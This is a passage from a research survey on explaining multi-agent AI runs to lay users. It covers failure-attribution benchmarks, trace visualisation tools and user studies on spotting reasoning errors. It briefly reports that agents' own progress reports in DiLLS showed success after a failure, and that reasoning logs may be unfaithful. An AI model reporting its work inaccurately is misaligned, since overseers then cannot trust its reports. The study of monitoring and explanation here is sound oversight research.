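
Because replay is demanding, most research tests how well a model can find the decisive error just by reading the trace. The standard test is Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025), which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Software assembled the team of agents for 126 of them, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

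Zhang and colleagues gave models the whole log at once, showed it step by step, or had them repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%. Agent accuracy is higher partly because agents act more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can choose the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

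Methods from October 2026 do considerably better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to estimate which earlier events each decision depended on, then checks whether the agent used that information faithfully. This is meant to distinguish an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the answer. The research agent in the tariff run made the same kind of error, and checking the handoff from D to C should catch it.

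ReCast, Jin and colleagues' method, uses a small trained network to rank the steps by how likely they are to be the root cause. The network bases its ranking on an open model's internal activity as that model processes each step, not on a model's stated opinion.

| Failed runs | Random guess, right step | BLADE, right agent | BLADE, right step | ReCast, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 16% | 67% | 54% | 45% |
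| Who&When, hand-designed team | 6% | 59% | 31% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, automatically assembled teams | 13% | not tested | not tested | 36% |
| TraceElephant, hand-designed team | 6% | not tested | not tested | 27% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 59–84% | 57–81% | 91% |

TraceElephant is Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The ranges for Who&When Pro cover three multi-agent systems, while ReCast's figure is for a broader selection of runs. These may not be the best results, since *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports higher step accuracy than its comparison methods on both parts of Who&When.

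The failures in the last row are artificial, so the result may be less of an advance than it looks. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of them, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. The location of the error is therefore known for certain, but inserting it may also make it easier to spot. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's record of its instructions. A method could have used this mismatch to find the error without understanding it, so they removed the record before testing.

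Their own check of handoffs also worked far better on the planted errors. In the artificial Magentic-One runs, a decision it flagged was the one that caused the failure 59.5% of the time. In the natural failures of Who&When, the figure was 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for unflagged decisions. For natural failures, a reader of traces can expect software to identify the right step between a quarter and a half of the time.

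Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the answer. The experts who labelled TraceElephant agreed only moderately well on the step before they discussed the difficult cases, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Canale and Soulis found that GPT-6 Astra, which chose the same step as the other models most often, came only eighth at repairing the runs. It may also be a mistake to ask readers to find the step. In replays of coding agents' work, *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step, and for the household it would be enough to know that the advice misquotes a price.

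In all of these benchmarks, the run is already known to have failed, which the household does not know. Canale and Soulis also tested five models on 87 runs as they unfolded, without telling the models how the runs would end. Before each irreversible action, a model could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could replace only one action per run. The models intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in 1 to 8 of the 25 that were heading for success. So a current model can often tell from a trace that something is going wrong, at least with a single agent in a simulated shop. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent than the failures did, so the models could simply have been recognising the weaker agents, but the false alarms gave no sign of this.

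### Traces and feature attribution

Before agents became common, explaining an AI system usually meant feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on one prediction. SHAP does this by comparing predictions with and without a feature across many combinations of the other features. LIME fits a simple model to the system's predictions for slightly altered inputs. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with reading traces. Their study covered only single agents and involved no human users.

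Feature attribution worked well on the kind of task it was designed for. For a simple program that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work, the ranking of influential words stayed much the same after slight changes to the text, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.61 for a small neural network doing the same task.

GPT-5 checked agents' traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool. It was not shown whether the agents had succeeded. The clearest sign of failure in the airline tasks was an agent losing track of the current situation, for example by working with an outdated booking. GPT-5 found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Some other faults had little connection with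 failure. Agents that called tools incorrectly succeeded slightly more often than the rest, perhaps because they were attempting more complex operations.

The researchers then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked departing from the user's intention first and losing track of the state second. Such a ranking describes what failed runs tend to have in common but cannot show where a particular run went wrong.

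Chaduvula and colleagues reasonably conclude that agents need explanations based on traces, but their experiment supports this less directly than it may seem. SHAP received only six flags per run and no individual steps, so it could not identify which step failed, and nobody checked GPT-5's findings against a known failing step. The sample is also small, and the published percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the counts given elsewhere in the paper are 28 and 22.

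The tariff run supports the same conclusion more simply. A feature-attribution method applied to the calculating agent could give high scores to "24 cents" and "20 euros", which did determine the result, but it could not score "a month" because those words were not in the agent's input. The trace shows them in the output of span D.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace records only the options the agents took. If the research agent never looked for a third supplier, the trace has no span for that supplier and nothing to suggest that a cheaper one exists. Designers who want users to see untaken options must have the system generate them separately.

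Traces also often lack context that shaped the run. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not the instructions and messages they received, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They tested the effect of missing context on 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system. With outputs alone, a diagnosing agent identified the responsible component in 54% of cases and the step in 17%. When it also had the inputs and a description of the system, those figures rose to 66% and 30%. Letting it rerun parts of the work raised step accuracy only to 33%, so the fuller record helped much more than the reruns did. The models tested are more than a year old, but newer models could not recover a missing instruction either.

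Other context lies outside the run. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary from a company that sells web agents, points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act, or within what limits. An auditor of the tariff service, for instance, would want to know whether the supplier had paid for its tariff to come first in the search.

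The trace also doesn't explain why the error happened. It shows that the research agent dropped "a month", but the agent may have overlooked the words, treated them as obvious or shortened the message to meet a length limit. A reasoning log might give one of these explanations, but the explanation may not be faithful to the agent's actual reasoning. Repeated replays could at least show whether the omission depends on the length limit.

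### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto propose combining these incomplete records in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which appears in both the survey by Raza and colleagues and *From Features to Actions*. The packet has three parts. The first is a readable explanation, such as a summary of the steps. The second is the evidence behind it, including the user's request, the tool results and the changes in the agents' plans or memory. The third is a set of verification signals that indicate how far the reader can rely on the explanation, such as the results of automatic checks for particular faults or of rerunning the task to see whether the outcome is the same.

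For the household, the first part could be "The new tariff costs 740 euros a year, 160 less than you pay now." The second would contain the price sheet and the research agent's message. The third might contain confirmation that the arithmetic is correct and a warning that the price sheet gives a monthly charge but the calculation uses a yearly one. That warning would be more useful to the household than the rest of the packet.

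Whether it appears depends on which checks the developer has chosen. A check of the arithmetic would pass. A rerun would also pass if the research agent shortened the message in the same way each time, and the household would then see two reassuring signals next to a wrong answer. Only a comparison between the message and its source would reveal the problem. The packet is a sensible list of what should accompany an explanation, but Chaduvula and colleagues used it to organise their analysis and did not test it on users. They also warn that their findings may not carry over to several agents working together, and the survey lists attribution among multiple agents as a major gap.

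### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and explanations, mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide on job applications, loans or public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs are for the companies and the authorities that supervise them. The people affected have no right to read the logs, but under Article 86 they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

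The Act originally set the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. On that timetable, the logging duties do not yet apply to anyone in December 2026. The right to an explanation also depends on a system being classified as high-risk.

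The household with the new tariff would gain little from these rules even after 2027. The Act does not list advice on electricity prices as a high-risk use, and Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes about a person, whereas the household decides for itself whether to switch.

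## Rationale visualisations: turning logs and traces into diagrams

A seven-row trace like the tariff run's hardly needs a diagram, but most records are much longer. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, mention a small reasoning model that wrote over 15,000 tokens per mathematics question on average. Diagramming such a record usually takes five steps: cutting it into units, labelling them, choosing the links between them, laying them out, and hiding the detail until the reader asks for it. Each step can lose information or add some that was not in the record.

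### From text to picture

Cutting a log into boxes affects what a reader can find, even though it looks mechanical. If a designer draws one box per agent for the tariff run, the visit to the price sheet is hidden inside the research agent's box, along with the only copy of the words "a month".

ReTrace, a tool that Felder and colleagues built to display the reasoning of a single model, DeepSeek-R1, starts a new step at every line break. In their example, an arithmetic problem about the price of a wallet, the model repeats its calculation on six short lines. The same calculation would have counted as one step if the model had written it as one paragraph. The share of steps that ReTrace shows as checking therefore depends partly on how the model formatted its text.

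*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the research agent filter what goes into the diagram. The agent reports each subtask after finishing it and is told not to report planning or debugging. This filtering makes the diagram easier to read but can leave out failed attempts that a reviewer would want to know about.

Labelling often requires another language model, which adds its own interpretation. ReTrace sends the log to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorts the lines into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer) and summarises each. In the wallet example, Gemini labelled the repeated calculation "Correction", a category meant for fixing mistakes, although the log contains no mistake and the model had only arrived at the same five dollars again. Gemini also wrote that the model had "rigorously verified" its answer, but the log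 contains no assessment of rigour. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model can misinterpret a log, and they link every summary to the original lines so that readers can check it.

The agents can also supply the labels. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prompts agents to assess their own work, then displays their replies as statuses such as "completed" or "failed" and as progress icons. In one run, a developer noticed that the agents had found an article's web address but failed to get the information from it, just as they had under their previous plan. The icon still indicated progress. Because these icons show the agents' own assessments, they can be as unfaithful as any other reasoning log.

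Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a similar worry among 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on actions they could observe. Their tool, VibeTrace, therefore builds its diagrams from recorded actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

Links are harder to get right than boxes. A link may mean that one step followed another, that it used the other's output, or that it provides evidence for a claim. A log records the order of steps, but a person or program has to infer the other relationships. In Graph of Trace, a separate monitor agent selects the earlier steps that each new step depends on. Five scientists checked the diagrams of seven research runs and judged 101 of 103 boxes and 120 of 125 links correct.

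The errors Gao and colleagues describe could still mislead a reader. The monitor sometimes left out the link from a preparatory step to the experiment that needed it, or did not connect every experiment to the final report. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, so that independent experiments looked like a sequence. Its instructions may contribute, since they require every box to have at least one parent, even when the right one is unclear. Someone tracing a bad result back along a false link would blame an unrelated step.

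A diagram's layout affects which parts of a log look important. ReTrace offers a space-filling view, which gives each phase a block of equal size, and a timeline, which gives each phase a length proportional to its number of steps. In one of the logs that Felder and colleagues used, 88.3% of the steps were checking. The space-filling view gives the checking phase the same space as every other phase, although a separate bar chart shows the real proportions. The timeline shows the proportions correctly but leaves little space for the first solution, which may be the part most worth reading.

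Most of these tools show an overview, and readers must click to see the original text. This design helps only if readers know when to click. One of the four experts who tried early versions of ReTrace described reading the summaries first and then not opening the smaller boxes. In the household example, "a month" would be inside one of those boxes.

### A failed run in which every box is complete

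After all five steps, the tariff run might look like this:

> Orchestrator: plan the comparison (complete) → Research agent: find the terms of the new tariff (complete) → Calculating agent: compare the yearly costs (complete) → Reviewing agent: check the calculation (complete) → Orchestrator: write the advice (complete)

Each "complete" label is accurate in the sense that the agent finished its task without an error message. But the chart would look the same if the research agent had passed on "a month" and the household had received the right advice, so however clear the chart is, it cannot help anyone tell right advice from wrong.

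More elaborate charts could have the same problem. VibeTrace colours failed actions red, but no action in the tariff run failed. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs diagrams from the logs of scientific agents. In its demonstration, a high-scoring run appeared as a direct path, while lower-scoring runs had branches and detours. The tariff run was also very direct, so its diagram could resemble that of the high-scoring run.

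XAGEN, the flowchart tool by Wang and colleagues, also rates output quality. The developer's configuration files determine the chart's structure, and the run determines only how the boxes light up. After each task, a language model judges whether the output meets the requirements. "Yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and a ring around the box shows the average over recent runs.

The judge receives the task description, the expected output, any expert feedback and the agent's answer, but not the sources the agent used. The research agent had to find the tariff's terms and returned a price per kWh and a standing charge, so its answer would look like a success. If the agent had received nine "yes" verdicts and one "unsure" in ten runs, its ring would show 95%. The household could easily mistake this summary of the agent's record for the probability that this price is right.

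Links would be more useful if they recorded whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or fails to support it, as they do in the graphs that *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes. In such a graph, the arrow from the price sheet to the yearly total of 740 euros could carry the warning "does not support: the charge is monthly". But a person or a model would first have to compare the two, and any mistake in that comparison would appear in the diagram.

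### Which form answers which question

The main forms differ in what they make easy to see, so a designer has to know what the reader wants to find out. The tariff run shows the differences:

| Form | Question it answers | What it would show of the tariff run | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flowchart | Which agent did what, and who received its work? | Five boxes in a row, ending with the advice | The wording of the messages between the boxes |
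| Timeline | In what order did things happen, and what took longest? | The research agent at work for 13 of the 41 seconds, the reviewing agent for 6 | A short step that decided the result |
| Space-filling view | What kinds of work does the record contain? | Equal blocks for planning, research, calculation and review | The order of the work and how much of each kind there was |
| Layered summary | Did the plan succeed, and where is a closer look worthwhile? | "Comparison complete", with the agents' steps and messages on lower levels | Any fault that the top level does not flag |

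Felder and colleagues also tried a diagram of boxes and arrows for a single model's reasoning but dropped it after their pilot. Such reasoning rarely branches, and crossing arrows made dense logs harder to follow. Arrows are more useful in a multi-agent system, where several agents may work at once and their results must be combined. Designers have also tried avatars for separate agents and cards for individual decisions.

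*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers switch between different views of an agent's work when they return to it after the agent has run unattended, often for more than an hour. A tree shows which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and six other views present the papers, experiments and findings it produced. For example, a table helps researchers compare papers, and a graph shows which experiment tested which hypothesis.

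The tree shows options the agent didn't take, which an ordinary trace leaves out. But in one phase of each work cycle, the instructions require the agent to list two or three alternatives it has put off, unless only one path is plausible. Runs in the main study averaged 22 such alternatives. The agent may have come up with some of them only because it had to list something, so a branch in the tree is weak evidence that the agent seriously considered that option.

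Readers can also have trouble understanding the pictures themselves. One participant who tried Atlas for a week found the table easy to use but couldn't tell why another view grouped the papers as it did. Suh and colleagues warn that flexible displays risk "relocating opacity from the agent's execution into the representation itself".

### Who tested the displays

The evaluations cover quite different readers and systems, and only some involve several agents:

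| Display | Source of the record | Participants | Compared with | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTrace, by Felder and colleagues | One model | 18 people from a university, 11 of them in computer science or engineering | Raw text of the reasoning | Answer questions about three reasoning logs |
| XAGEN, by Wang and colleagues | Several agents | 8 people from the developers' own organisation, with varying experience of building AI systems | Raw logs and a commercial dashboard | Improve two faulty workflows |
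| DiLLS, by Sheng and colleagues | Several agents | 12 developers of multi-agent systems | The log in order of time | Explain why an answer was wrong |
| VibeTrace, by Yan and colleagues | A coding agent that can call sub-agents | 20 people with experience of coding agents | The agent's ordinary logs | Answer questions about runs and their errors |
| Graph of Trace, by Gao and colleagues | One research agent | 5 scientists | Dialogue, logs and code | Rate the display after using it to reproduce published research |
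| Atlas, by Suh and colleagues | Mostly single agents | 14 researchers who use agents | Chat and a document viewer | Review work on their own research questions |

ReTrace comes closest to a test with lay users, since seven participants came from the humanities, social sciences or natural sciences, but it gives no separate results for those seven. Each participant used all three displays, each with a different problem: a logic puzzle, a simple sum and a question about dates in a history text.

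Both pictures helped participants understand what the model had done. On a scale from 0 to 2, their summaries of its strategy had a median score of 1.5 with either picture and 1 with the raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". The median rating for ease was 6 out of 7 for the timeline, 5 for the space-filling view and 4 for the raw text. Workload was lowest with the space-filling view, at 12.5 out of 100 compared with 20.5 for the raw text. The time participants took did not differ significantly.

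Participants also estimated what share of the reasoning was checking. Their median error fell from 14.6 percentage points with the raw text to 0.3 with the pictures, but both pictures displayed the percentage, so participants only had to read it. A harder task was to find the step at which the model became confident of its answer. Of the 18 participants, 13 found it with the space-filling view, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline.

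The diagrams did not help participants judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the space-filling view and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check without diagrams, which left almost no room for improvement, and harder problems might have given a different result. Participants rated the reasoning as slightly more logical in the space-filling view, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with 4 for the other displays, although the reasoning was the same. If that small difference is real, the layout made the reasoning seem more logical without helping participants judge the answer.

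### What the displays did for builders

XAGEN is based on interviews with 12 practitioners, including seven developers and two specialists in other fields with limited knowledge of AI. The practitioners wanted to see each agent's task, inputs and outputs, and to know which agent had caused a failure. One complained that agents keep going "even though nothing went right".

In the test, Wang and colleagues set up two teams of agents to produce poor work, such as a web page without its styling. The eight participants rated XAGEN above the logs and dashboard for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. Some copied the judge's comments straight into the agents' instructions. The test didn't measure how quickly or accurately participants found faults, so it mainly shows that a small group of colleagues preferred the tool. Wang and colleagues plan to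 add objective measures.

The evidence for DiLLS is somewhat stronger. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes examining one wrong answer with the layered summary and up to 20 minutes examining another with the ordinary log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The summary especially helped them notice bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see when reading one message at a time. Average confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5.

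Developers using DiLLS also agreed with each other more. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures found in a case were reported by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% with the log. But Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures to check the reports against, and nobody tested a repair. The developers may have agreed because the same icons directed them to the same places. Since the icons are based on the agents' own assessments, they could lead developers to make the same mistakes as well as find the same real failures.

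VibeTrace provides the clearest objective result. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with its diagrams and 76% with the ordinary logs, and averaged 44 seconds per question instead of almost 100. This is good evidence that a diagram can help existing users of coding agents follow a run and find errors.

The scientists who used Graph of Trace gave it an average usability score of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for the raw material. The size of the difference is doubtful, because one of the scores used to calculate the 2.51 is 0.8, which is below the scale's stated minimum of 1.

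Atlas's users were researchers, who often know enough about the subject to question the result. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat. Median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat. The chat contained the same account of the paths the agent had pursued, put off and ruled out, so for these decisions the tree helped by making that information easier to find.

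In a week-long trial with six of the participants, one had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A household would need to make this kind of discovery about its tariff, but this is a single case, and Suh and colleagues measured only participants' opinions of the tool, not whether they checked results more accurately.

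### Why this evidence does not carry over to the household

None of these studies tested non-expert users deciding whether to accept a multi-agent system's answer. Success with builders is encouraging for the design of such displays, but the household's task differs in several ways.

The developers in the DiLLS study knew that the answer was wrong, so looking for faults was worthwhile. Finding more errors could mislead the household, which doesn't know whether its answer is wrong, because correct runs often contain errors too, as in the debates studied by Pitre and colleagues. To test whether a display helps people judge an answer, researchers would have to include correct answers and count how many of them people wrongly reject.

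Builders also need different information. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight people on another trace viewer, with 14 or 15 questions per run on topics such as how the agent had spent its time and what it had produced. Someone could answer every question like these about the tariff run without knowing that the standing charge was monthly.

The participants also had more help than the household, which has two minutes and perhaps a phone. DiLLS users received a five-minute tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, and Felder and colleagues recommended a monitor of at least 27 inches. A developer who finds the shortened message can change the research agent's instructions and run the system again, but the household can only accept the advice, reject it or look up the standing charge itself. A link to the price sheet might be more useful than a diagram for looking up the charge.

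## Understanding: what non-experts can find in a display

Before the household can use a log, a trace or a diagram to judge its tariff advice, it has to understand what it is looking at. Researchers often call a display interpretable when people manage this, but the word covers four different things:

- finding the display easy, for example reading the flowchart of the tariff run without effort
- feeling that one understands it ("I can see how they got to 160 euros")
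- describing how the parts depend on each other, for example that the advice depends on the yearly total and the total on the standing charge
- locating an error, in this case the message that lost the words "a month"

Researchers usually measure ease and the feeling of understanding with questionnaires, but for the other two they need tasks that show what people have worked out. Someone can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. The household might correctly explain that the total depends on the standing charge but not notice that 20 euros is a monthly amount. A neighbour who knows that suppliers usually bill the charge monthly might spot the error without following the rest of the calculation.

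### Feeling sure and being right

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Reading an explanation doesn't test understanding in this way. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found fluent text can strengthen the illusion by making people feel they understand more without improving their comprehension.

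Their own experiment involved 559 lay users in the United States, most of them graduates. Each user worked with one model to answer ten logic questions of the kind used for admission to US law schools. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full raw log and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers had chosen questions that the models got right half the time.

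| What participants saw | Questions they got right | Questions they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Summary and answer | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Full log, then answer | 5.5 | 7.9 |

In all three groups, participants' estimates of their performance correlated with their real scores at only about 0.1 or less, so people who thought they had done well had hardly done better than the others. Those who saw a summary found the system more appealing and trusted it more than those who saw only answers, but they scored no better. The low scores with the full log are harder to interpret, because that log came from gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5 and participants had to ask for the answer. Participants' estimates of their own performance also measure only indirectly whether they felt they understood a display.

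Ratings of ease can also be misleading. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make one model's reasoning easier to check by dividing it into self-contained steps. Labels identified goals, premises and results, and clicking on one part highlighted the others it depended on. Eighty lay users each checked four solutions to short mathematical word problems, two right and two wrong. Thirty-seven of them saw the new display, and the other 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text.

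The new display got better ratings for ease (6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7) and usefulness (5.8, compared with 5.4). But its users judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for readers of ordinary text and 50% for guessing. Only 13 of its 37 users recognised a mistake in either of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text. The differences in judging and correcting solutions were not statistically significant, so the new display may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped people check solutions. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefits. The diagrams that Felder and colleagues tested similarly helped people summarise a model's strategy but not judge its answer.

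### Planted errors in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared preferences with performance in more detail. Their 50 participants came from university classes taught by the lead investigator, who did not screen them for technical knowledge. All the reasoning came from one model, GPT-5, in six formats:

- a direct answer, without a request for reasoning
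- plain step-by-step text
- several separate attempts, with a majority vote on the answer
- plan-then-solve, which sets out a plan before carrying it out
- subproblems, solved in order
- a general template from earlier problems, applied to the new one

Each participant worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. They identified the important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and said how far they would rely on the reasoning in the third. For the error task, the researchers inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the texts.

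| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms on correct reasoning | Correct step, among those who named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-then-solve | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Subproblems | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
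| Template | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

The other five participants saw no difference in helpfulness. Plan-then-solve was the most popular format, but plain text led to fewer false alarms and much better localisation.

The difference in false alarms is only three responses, and an exact test shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, although it may be a cautious answer. The difference in localisation is much less likely to be due to chance. The percentages leave out people who did not name a step, but the gap is still large when they are included (21 of 24 for plain text and 12 of 24 for plan-then-solve).

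The format may not explain all of that gap, because the planted errors could have been harder to identify in some formats than in others. None of the 12 people who located the error in a plan-then-solve text identified its type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. A mistake in a plan can also reappear when the model carries out the plan, giving readers two plausible locations for the error.

The researchers inserted errors into all six formats for arithmetic and logic problems. For questions that required facts from several passages, they inserted errors only into the subproblem and template formats, where they could change a fact cleanly. The results for those two formats therefore cover more types of problem than those for the other four. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between plain text and plan-then-solve.

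In every format, 92% to 96% of participants shown a planted error either named a step or said they could not determine where the error was. The format therefore mainly affected whether they found the error, rather than whether they suspected one. Suspicion might be enough for the household, which could then look up the standing charge. But the students knew they were looking for errors, and the texts averaged fewer than four steps. The researchers had also kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, which probably favoured easy ones. A student could solve such a short problem and compare the result with the answer shown, which is much harder with a long multi-agent run.

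### What the students preferred

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match their performance. The overall vote is weak evidence for this, because plan-then-solve beat plain text by only two votes. Plain text also got the highest rating for ease, at 4.1 out of 5, and 21 of the 50 students chose it as the clearest way to see how a problem was solved, so students evidently noticed some of its advantages.

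The mismatch is clearer for the subproblem format. More students chose it than any other format for evaluating a solution critically and for seeing where reasoning went wrong, yet it had the highest rate of false alarms. Their choice was partly right, because the format came second for locating errors. Ease was also a poor guide to how well a format helped students find errors. Students rated subproblems 3.3 for ease and the direct answer 3.7, but among those who named a step, 90.5% found the error with subproblems and only 60% with the direct answer.

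Plan-then-solve got the most votes for showing how steps relate to each other, with 15 to plain text's 6. To test this kind of understanding, the researchers asked participants which step led most directly to the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact. Correct answers to these questions are hard to define, so the researchers measured how much participants agreed instead of marking their replies right or wrong. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

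Agreement was low. For the most important step, it ranged from 0.11 with the template to 0.37 with several attempts and a vote. Plan-then-solve (0.26) did no better than plain text (0.30) on that step, but it did better on the supporting step (0.30 compared with 0.07), so the students who preferred it may have had good reason to.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the question. In the tariff calculation, one reader could defend the addition of the standing charge as the most important step, and another could defend the comparison with 900 euros. Asking what happens to the advice if the standing charge changes would be more informative, because that question has a definite answer.

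### Noticing what is missing

The errors in the study by Lim and colleagues were wrong numbers and false premises, which a reader could see on the page. The tariff run, by contrast, went wrong because two words were missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) included omissions of this kind in an experiment with 800 lay users, all US crowd workers. Each person saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, one model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

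The researchers left some of the reasoning free of errors and put one error into the rest. The error was the omission of a step the argument needed, a contradiction between two steps, or a hallucinated detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

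| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Even the low figure for omissions may overstate how often participants noticed the missing step. They answered only yes or no, so some may have objected to something else, as 15.5% did when the reasoning was clean. Compared with clean reasoning, objections rose by 24 percentage points for omissions, 54 for contradictions and 51 for hallucinations.

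Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but nothing on the page alerts them to an omission. They may also fill in the missing premise themselves and assume it was too obvious to mention. Sometimes they will be right, so Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may not have looked like real failures of reasoning.

Language models had the same difficulty. Six models checking the same reasoning found 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, a model found 31% of omissions when asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when also given definitions of the three error types. The false alarm rate was 20% both times. Telling the model to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the error-free reasoning. Similar instructions might help people, but Park and colleagues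 did not test this.

### Agreement and a confident tone

Participants who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Those who reported an error tended to agree less (−0.29) and trust the system less (−0.45). The close link between agreement and trust is unsurprising, because participants had seen only one verdict when the researchers asked whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments, and they had little else to base their answer on. The correlation doesn't show that agreement made them read less carefully.

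There is better evidence that the verdict affected what people called an error. The researchers prepared each situation with both a right and a wrong verdict, judged by the answers in their set of moral questions. When the reasoning had no planted error, 4% of participants reported an error if the verdict was right and 27% if it was wrong. When the reasoning had an omission, the figures were 31% and 48%. Some participants probably took a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. That may have been reasonable, since an argument for a wrong verdict must contain a mistake somewhere, even if it has none of the three planted errors.

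When participants missed an error, they trusted the system almost as much as when the reasoning had no errors. Average trust was 3.12 when they missed an error, 3.23 when there was none, and 1.99 when they reported one.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged version and "clearly" or "without doubt" for a confident one. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The drop was largest for omissions. These percentages seem to include the clean reasoning, because they are well below the average for the flawed reasoning alone. A confident tone may therefore also prevent some false alarms, but readers who cannot check an argument cannot tell whether the tone is sparing them a false alarm or making them miss a real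 error.

### Where visible reasoning helped

Some studies are more favourable. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) gave 84 online participants data analysis tasks to do with a single agent. Showing users the agent's chain of thought improved "representational fidelity", the extent to which users obtain complete, clear, correct and meaningful information from a system. The results also suggested that it indirectly improved task performance.

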